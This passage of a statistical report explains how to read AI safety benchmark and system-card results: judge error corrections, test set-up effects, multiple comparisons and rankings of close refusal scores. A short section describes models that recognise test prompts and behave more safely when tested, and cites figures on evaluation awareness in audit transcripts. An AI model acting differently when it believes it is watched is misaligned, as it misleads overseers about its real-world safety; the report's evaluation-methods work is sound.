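A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models actually fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the observed failure rates are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, a mistake the judges rarely made with other models.

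The largest human check of safety judges in this report is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which has 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under several kinds of attack. An automated judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but the human labellers agreed on only 1,437. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were right slightly more than half the time on average. The HarmBench judge's accuracy on responses to plain requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

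These accuracy figures are too low for an ordinary benchmark, because the sample leaves out the responses that the first judge passed, most of which were probably easy refusals. The variation between models is more worrying for anyone comparing A with B.

Using several judges only partly corrects for judge error. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were almost unanimous on some types of request but still disagreed with the human labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that juries of several models were more robust than single judges but remained sensitive to wording. Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a GPT judge and a Llama judge agreed on about 75% of HarmBench responses from 16 small models, and their disagreements were enough to make the models' ranking unstable.

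### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true failure rate:

*f* = (observed failure rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Correcting an observed rate of 6.5% gives (0.065 − 0.03)/0.87, or about 4%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to AI judges.

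In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labelled. Let *o* be the observed failure rate on *n* items, *q*₁ the sensitivity estimated from *m*₁ unsafe responses, and *q*₀ the specificity estimated from *m*₀ safe ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *f*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ + (1 − *f*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀] / *J*².

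Only the first term shrinks as the benchmark grows. For the model that truly fails 2% of 500 items, the standard error would be 1.1 points if the judge's error rates were known exactly. When those rates are estimated from 100 safe and 100 unsafe responses, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval includes zero. Even unlimited benchmark items would only reduce the standard error to 1.9 points.

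Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because almost all of the model's responses are safe. With 180 safe and 20 unsafe responses in the calibration set, the standard error falls from 2.2 to 1.8 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to choose the best split between safe and unsafe responses.

Their interval also includes small adjustments like those of Agresti and Coull. They simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels. The corrected intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did, except at a few true scores where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

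Human labels also contain errors. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers blindly rechecked 84 responses on which the automated judge's verdict differed from the first human label, and changed 18 of the human labels. Reviewing disagreements alone can only make the judge look better, because it leaves out any response that both the judge and the first labeller got wrong.

### When the correction becomes unstable

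Dividing by *J* magnifies every error in the numerator, so the correction is least reliable for judges with a low *J*, whose results most need correcting. With a *J* of 0.2, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

Low failure rates are hard to estimate even with a good judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge that decided whether reviewers of scientific papers had made similar points was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its estimated false-alarm rate was therefore 3.2%, and correcting for false alarms makes any observed rate below that negative, which the researchers set to zero. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 1.1% to 9.0%. If a safety judge with this record flagged 5% of responses, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere between zero and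 4.5%.

The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals by using a bootstrap that redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity along with the data. They acknowledged that the method assumes the same error rates for every pair.

The correction doesn't help when the judge flags no responses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, argues that a 0% rate from a judge puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people have checked some responses independently. By the rule of three, if the judge flags none of 500 responses, its flagging rate is probably below 0.6%. If the judge catches only one failure in five, the bound on the true failure rate is five times as high, or 3%, and if nobody knows what share of failures it catches, no bound can be set.

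### Rival corrections

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), people label a random sample of the tested model's responses, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the observed rate. This does not require estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge less weight if its verdicts predict the human labels poorly.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They tested both methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The Rogan–Gladen 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless. The PPI intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and the PPI++ intervals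 were 27 to 30 points wide. The judges were poor, with estimated values of *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, so the difference in width would be smaller with a better judge.

Lee and colleagues defend the older Rogan–Gladen correction on different grounds, since it requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same, while PPI requires a calibration sample with the same share of failures as the test. Suppose half of the calibration responses are unsafe because the evaluator wanted enough failures to study. The share flagged by the judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity is then, on average, 3.5 percentage points below the true share. For the model that truly fails 2% of the time, PPI would add 3.5 points to the 4.7% that the judge flags and report 8.2%. A random sample avoids this problem, but 100 random responses from that model would contain only about two failures.

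A judge's verdicts add little to a corrected estimate when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 2%, the formulas of Chen and colleagues imply that PPI++ with this judge and unlimited judged responses improves precision only as much as collecting about 50% more human labels would. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is at least 0.4. This judge reaches 0.62 for a model that fails 8% of the time but only 0.33 for one that fails 2%. With 500 responses each from A and B, it may be simpler to have people label all 1,000.

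### Correcting a comparison

Correcting for the judge's errors is riskier when comparing two models, because evaluators may measure the error rates once and use them for both. If the rates differ between the models, the shared correction enlarges the false gap. In the example where A and B are equally safe, the two-point gap would become 2.3 points.

Fiedler tested this on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with questions from MMLU-Pro. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one, so the true scores were known. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, and 95% intervals in brackets:

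| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction put the better model 33 points behind. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so checking the judge on each model's answers would have clearly revealed the problem. In maths, the difference in *J* was not statistically significant, yet the raw verdicts and the shared correction both produced a significant gap between two models that were practically tied. A and B are about as close, and a judge that passes this kind of check could still produce their two-point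 gap.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when those figures look bad. PPI++ did best overall but still missed the true lead in biology. These results concern accuracy, and the studies of these corrections include no comparable test on safety verdicts.

### Changes in the test set-up

Technical details that a leaderboard rarely mentions can also move a failure rate. Beyer and colleagues measured the attack success rate of one method against one model, Llama 3.1 8B, while changing the software settings. The settings were all ones that a careful researcher might have chosen:

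| Change from the baseline | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| A different chat template (the hidden text around a user's message) | 85% |
| A different rule for filtering test inputs | 73% or 78% |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers in the model | 71% |

The highest and lowest results are 14 points apart, seven times the margin between A and B. Leaving out the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) lowered the rate to 47%.

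The five results in the table have a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If that is typical of the choices different laboratories make, one laboratory's result on 500 items has a total error of about 5.7 points, and using 50,000 items would reduce it only to 5.4. This estimate is rough because it uses only five results, and one of them differs from the baseline by a single point, which could easily be chance. The method tested was also a strong attack, and results for plain requests may depend less on these choices.

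Using the same set-up for both models removes part of the problem, but a template that suits one model may not suit the other. Adding more prompts cannot show whether A's lead depends on the set-up, but running both models under several reasonable set-ups can.

### The choice of items

Few safety benchmarks are random samples. Their developers write prompts to cover chosen categories, borrow from older sets and remove prompts that seem too easy or unclear. One can therefore object that a confidence interval for new items has no population to refer to, because the 95% describes what would happen over repeated random draws and the items weren't drawn at random. Fiedler makes the same reservation about his own intervals, which apply beyond the questions he used only if those questions are representative of some wider set.

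The usual defence of the interval is that it rests on a stated assumption that the items behave like independent draws from the prompts the same authors might have written by the same method. Under that assumption, the interval shows how far the score could move through chance alone and excludes every other source of error. Beyer and colleagues treat it this way. For a model that fails 75 of 150 prompts, they calculate an interval of 41.7 to 58.3%, and add that the true uncertainty about real-world robustness is probably much larger.

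This defence works better for doubting a difference than for establishing one. If a two-point gap could easily arise by chance even under these favourable assumptions, it isn't reliable evidence about new prompts. A significant gap shows only that the models differ on prompts like these. The minimum also depends on the stated statistical model, as with XSTest's ten fixed types of prompt.

A different mix of prompts can reverse the result. Suppose that 400 of the 500 items are blunt requests, of which A fails 4%, and 100 are subtle ones, of which it fails 24%. B fails 10% of each. The totals are 40 failures for A and 50 for B, as before. If half of the harmful requests in real use are subtle, A will fail 14% of all harmful requests and B 10%. A is safer only if fewer than 30% are subtle. Making the benchmark ten times as large with the same mix would not reveal this unless results for the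 two types were reported separately.

Some items don't belong in a safety test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Adding more prompts like these would make the estimate more precise, but it would still measure the wrong thing.

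### When two failure rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate validly measures its quantity.

Their example of incoherence is a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For the first method, a request counted as a success if the most harmful-looking of 392 responses passed the judge's test for harm, while the second method was allowed only one response per request. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

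They recommend meeting the first condition by writing down what counts as harm, which distribution of harmful requests the test is about, and what resources the attacker has. Stating the distribution also answers part of the objection about populations, because evaluators can then look for prompts that represent it. Beyer and colleagues suggest collecting real requests from public chat logs. To meet the second condition, evaluators should report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method.

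A and B meet the first condition if both attempted the same prompts, once each, under the same rules. Whether they meet the second depends on the judge and can't be determined from their pass rates.

### Leaked items and models that recognise a test

A benchmark score also stops predicting a model's pass rate on new prompts if the items have leaked into its training data. Suppose A and B both have a true pass rate of 90% on new prompts, but A has seen 100 of the 500 items in training and now passes all of them. A will pass about 360 of the other 400, for a total of 460 (92%). Adding more items from the same public source would preserve this false lead, while testing on newly written prompts that the developer has never seen would remove it.

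New prompts don't help if a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves more safely as a result. If A recognises half of the items as test prompts and fails 6% of those but 10% of the rest, it will again score 92%, although it would fail 10% of the time in real use. To detect this, evaluators can compare the model's failure rate on obvious test prompts with its rate on the same requests written to look like ordinary use.

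## How should a published table of many close safety scores be read?

AI developers publish many of their safety scores in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The tables in these cards often list several recent models whose scores differ by a point or two. Many of the tables omit figures needed to test whether any one difference is real. The tables also contain so many differences that a few will look real by chance.

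The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in 2026, is a good example. This table gives the share of harmful requests to which each model gave a harmless response:

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (±0.73%) | 99.53% (±0.08%) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16%) | 98.54% (±0.14%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (±0.15%) | 99.20% (±0.07%) |
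| Fable 5 | 96.94% (±0.21%) | 99.54% (±0.07%) |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (±0.20%) | not available |

The models had no standing instructions on the API, the interface that software developers use. On Claude.ai, the consumer website, they had Anthropic's system prompt, which includes safety instructions.

### What current system cards leave out

Anthropic says the prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. It doesn't state, in the table or the text around it, how many prompts there were, how many responses were collected for each, or what the ± sign means. The same details are missing from the corresponding table in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July. The Fable 5.1 card gives more detail for some other tests. A new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and a test of cybersecurity safeguards has eight runs per model.

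OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) labels the brackets in its table of jailbreak results as 95% confidence intervals, so readers don't have to guess what they mean. But OpenAI had attacker models write the jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older models' low scores partly reflect the choice of prompts. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI dismisses a lower score on hateful image requests as "not statistically significant" without giving the test or p-value alongside.

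Sometimes readers need only the number of transcripts to tell whether a gap is significant. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises incomplete disclosure in the card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested influenced the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If the transcripts are independent, the seven-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is significant with about 370 transcripts per model. The one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 would need about 17,600 per model.

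Scores on public benchmarks are easier to check than scores on private test sets, because anyone can look up how many items a public benchmark contains. Beyer and colleagues could therefore test o1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on XSTest using only a chart and the benchmark's item count.

### Working out what ± means

One result in the Anthropic tables rules out reading the ± as one standard error. In the Opus 5 card, Fable 5 wrongly refused 0.12% (±0.15%) of harmless requests about child safety. If a model fails *k* of *n* items, its failure rate is *k*/*n* and the standard error is about √*k*/*n*, which is the failure rate divided by √*k*. The standard error is therefore never larger than the failure rate. The ± here is larger, but it could be a 95% margin.

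Results from a test of long conversations about suicide and self-harm also suggest that the ± figures are 95% margins rather than standard errors. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% (±14%) of the conversations. As a 95% margin, ±14 points implies about 50 conversations. As a standard error, it would imply 12 or 13, and no whole number of passes out of 12 or 13 rounds to 60%. Opus 5 scored 69% (±9%), which as a 95% margin implies about 100 conversations. It would have about twice as many because Anthropic pooled its results with and without extended thinking, while Fable 5.1 always uses extended thinking.

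The ± is very probably a 95% margin. Readers shouldn't have to work this out, and the two interpretations of the ± can lead to very different conclusions.

### Testing the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5

On the API, Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 by 1.67 points. Dividing the two margins by 1.96 gives standard errors of 0.37 and 0.08 points, so the unpaired standard error of the gap is

√(0.37² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.38 points.

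The gap is 4.4 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001 and a 95% interval of 0.9 to 2.4 points for Opus 5's lead. If the ± had meant one standard error, the p-value would have been 0.025. A paired test would probably be more precise, but it requires item-level results or the correlation between the two models' results, and the table gives neither.

Fable 5.1's margin on the API is also oddly wide. Its ±0.08% margin on Claude.ai corresponds to about 28,000 independent responses, while its ±0.73% margin on the API corresponds to only 3,600. With 28,000 responses, the API margin would be about ±0.26%. Anthropic may have run a smaller test on the API or calculated this margin differently, or the figure may be a misprint.

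Clustering is a bigger worry, because a test in seven languages may well contain translations of the same prompts, and the evaluators may have collected several answers to each. If the published margins were calculated without accounting for this, they are too narrow for a claim about new prompts. The gap would stop being significant if the true standard error were 2.2 times as large (a design effect of five). With the intraclass correlation of 0.28 implied by Miller's multilingual maths results, seven translations of each prompt give a design effect of 2.7, and the gap remains significant. Seven translations with five answers each could give a design effect of 10.5, which would raise the p-value to about 0.18.

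Anthropic's reading of the transcripts makes it unlikely that Opus 5's 1.67-point lead over Fable 5.1 is pure chance. Most of the lead came from requests about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. If the 16 policy areas have equal numbers of prompts, the two models differ by at least 13 points on drugs. The lead also depends on the grading, which Anthropic describes as deliberately conservative. Many of the responses counted as harmful actively discouraged drug use.

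The order reverses on Claude.ai, where Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 0.99 points (95% interval 0.8 to 1.2). Both gaps are probably real for the prompts tested, but they favor different models, so the table doesn't support a general claim that either model is safer. The first column is more relevant to someone building software on the API without a system prompt, and the second to someone choosing a model on the website.

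### When the same model gets a new score

Fable 5's harmless rate on Claude.ai is 98.51% (±0.14%) in the Opus 5 card and 99.54% (±0.07%) in the Fable 5.1 card. If these were two separate tests of an unchanged system, the difference would be about 13 standard errors. Anthropic attributes such changes to "routine evaluation updates" and gives no further detail beside the table.

The update affected the models unequally. Opus 5 scored 98.54% on Claude.ai in both cards, but it was practically tied with Fable 5 in July and trails it by a full point in the later card. The printed margins don't cover this kind of change, which is as large as many of the gaps readers care about. OpenAI likewise warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. Readers should compare models only within one card, preferably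 the latest.

### How many false alarms to expect

Across 20 independent comparisons of equally safe models, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Fable 5.1 card has eight results of this kind: harmful and harmless requests overall, and harmful requests, harmless requests and long conversations for both child safety and self-harm. Readers can compare Fable 5.1 with four earlier models on the API and three on Claude.ai, which makes 56 comparisons. If all the models were equally safe, about 2.8 comparisons would be significant on average. The comparisons aren't independent, because they all use Fable 5.1's scores. This doesn't change the average, but it does affect the chance of at least one false alarm.

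Statisticians have several ways to allow for this. Of the 16 comparisons between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, nine have a margin for both models. The other seven include a score of 0% or 100%, which Anthropic prints without a margin. The table lists the nine by unpaired p-value, calculated by treating ± as a 95% margin. The last two columns give each row's threshold under two of the corrections described below.

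| Comparison | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | p-value | Holm | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Claude.ai | 99.53% | 98.54% | below 0.00001 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| Harmful requests, API | 94.67% | 96.34% | 0.00001 | 0.0063 | 0.0111 |
| Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.011 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 |
| Self-harm conversations, API | 60% | 69% | 0.29 | 0.0083 | 0.0222 |
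| Self-harm conversations, Claude.ai | 94% | 90% | 0.49 | 0.0100 | 0.0278 |
| Child safety conversations, API | 84% | 86% | 0.59 | 0.0125 | 0.0333 |
| Harmless child safety requests refused, Claude.ai | 0.17% | 0.19% | 0.87 | 0.0167 | 0.0389 |
| Self-harm requests, API | 99.30% | 99.28% | 0.92 | 0.0250 | 0.0444 |
| Harmless self-harm requests refused, Claude.ai | 0.45% | 0.45% | 1.00 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

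The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so with nine tests, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0056. The first two gaps meet this threshold. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests are related.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on, and the method stops at the first one that fails. Here it stops at the third row, since 0.011 is above 0.05/7, or about 0.0071.

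The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the gaps flagged as real. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *i*-th with *i* × 0.05/9, and flags every gap up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. It now flags the third gap, because the p-value of 0.011 is below the threshold of 0.0167. The method keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% for independent tests and for many positively correlated ones.

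Whether the table shows that Fable 5.1 refuses fewer harmless requests than Opus 5 on Claude.ai therefore depends on the correction. Because the published scores and margins are rounded, they are compatible with any p-value from about 0.003 to 0.03, and all three thresholds fall within that range.

The Bonferroni threshold also depends on how many tests are counted. It is 0.0056 for these nine comparisons and 0.0009 for all 56. It is better to fix the number before seeing the results, because a developer who chooses it afterward can usually find one that gives the desired answer. The API gap on harmful requests is significant at both thresholds, if the margins already account for clustering.

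### Should evaluators correct safety alarms?

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose a developer compares a new model with the old one on 20 paired tests of 500 items each, and the models get different results on 10% of the items in each test. The new model is truly two points worse on two of the tests and no different on the other 18. At the 5% level, each regression has a 29% chance of being detected. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, the chance is 5%.

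| Average per release | Uncorrected | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Real regressions detected (of two) | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| False regressions reported | 0.45 | 0.02 |

The correction prevents 0.43 false alarms per release but lets 0.48 more real regressions go undetected. Under these assumptions, it is worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least as much harm as a missed regression. A false alarm inside a laboratory usually leads to a few days of retesting, while a missed regression reaches users, so the argument against correcting internal alarms is strong.

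The argument for a stricter threshold is that a team that sees a false alarm with every second release may learn to explain alarms away, including the real ones. Retesting on new prompts is a better remedy, because a model as safe as the previous release would show a significant regression again only 2.5% of the time. However, the retest needs to be larger than the original, because another 500 items would probably miss a real two-point loss.

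It makes sense to correct the improvements a developer advertises for multiple comparisons, but to leave warnings uncorrected. A developer who announces the best few of 56 results is choosing them because they look good, and nobody is harmed if a real one-point improvement goes unannounced for a while.

Anthropic partly follows this pattern. It names tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism as areas where Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in long conversations, even though it considers the two models comparable overall. But it also calls their self-harm performance comparable, with scores of 60% and 54% in long conversations. Each score has a margin of 14 points, so an unpaired test would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 28 points or more. The scores are therefore consistent with a large improvement, no change or a substantial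 loss. OpenAI's dismissal of the lower score on hateful images has the same weakness unless the test was large enough to rule out a loss that matters.

### What first place means

Rankings add another form of selection, since the model at the top is there partly because of luck. Suppose several models all have a true pass rate of 92%, and each takes its own random sample of 500 items. The table shows the average results in percentage points:

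| Number of equal models | Best minus worst | Best minus second | Best score minus true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

If ten models have the same true pass rate, an ordinary unpaired test has a 63% chance of finding a significant difference between the highest and lowest scores. Ten models form 45 pairs, and picking the most extreme pair amounts to testing all of them. After a Bonferroni correction for 45 tests, a significant gap has to exceed about 5.6 points instead of 3.4.

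These gaps are smaller when the models are tested on the same items. If the scores of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, the average difference between the best and worst of ten falls from 3.7 to 2.6 points. Even so, a two-point lead at the top of a long leaderboard is weaker evidence than the same lead between two models chosen in advance.

In Anthropic's table, the highest API score is in bold (Mythos 5, 97.09%) and the second highest is underlined (Fable 5, 96.94%). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. If that was already true of version 5, and Anthropic tested both without the extra safeguards, the top two scores came from testing the same model twice.

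The 0.15-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is well within chance (p = 0.31). Both lead Sonnet 5, which scored 96.67%, with p-values of 0.001 for Mythos 5 and 0.04 for Fable 5. The five models form ten pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, and only Mythos 5 would be significantly safer than Sonnet 5. Readers who sort models into "different" and "not different" can expect contradictions like this near the threshold. The confidence intervals for the leads, 0.2 to 0.7 points for Mythos 5 and 0.0 to 0.5 points for Fable 5, make it much clearer that the results agree.

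### What a table needs to state

A reader can judge a close result only if the developer reports how it was produced. For models A and B, the following would be enough, with invented details where the example so far has none:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Distinct prompts, and any shared templates or translations | 500 prompts, none with a shared source |
| Responses per prompt and total failures | One response each; A failed 40, B failed 50 |
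| Score with a named interval, including for 0% and 100% | A 92% (95% Wilson interval 89.3 to 94.1%), B 90% (87.1 to 92.3%) |
| Items that only one model passed | 30 for A, 20 for B |
| Difference with its own interval | 2.0 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.8) |
| Comparisons made, including unpublished ones | One of 20 |
| Judge, and its error rates on each model | Sensitivity and specificity from human labels for A and for B |
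| Model settings and changes since the last report | Same system prompt and temperature; no changes to prompts or grading |

When items share a source, the developer should compute intervals that account for this clustering and state the number of clusters. When each prompt has several responses, the counts of items that only one model passed no longer describe the data fully. The developer can instead publish the paired standard error, as Miller recommends, and state whether it applies to the tested prompts or to new ones.

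Developers have a fair reason not to publish their private prompts, which could help attackers or end up in a later model's training data. Publishing most of these figures would reveal nothing about the prompts. A developer could also release item-level results without the text, giving only an item number, a cluster number and each model's passes and failures. If each model answers every prompt once, readers need only two counts per pair of models to run McNemar's test, a basic paired test. Five models form ten pairs, so 20 counts would cover every comparison.
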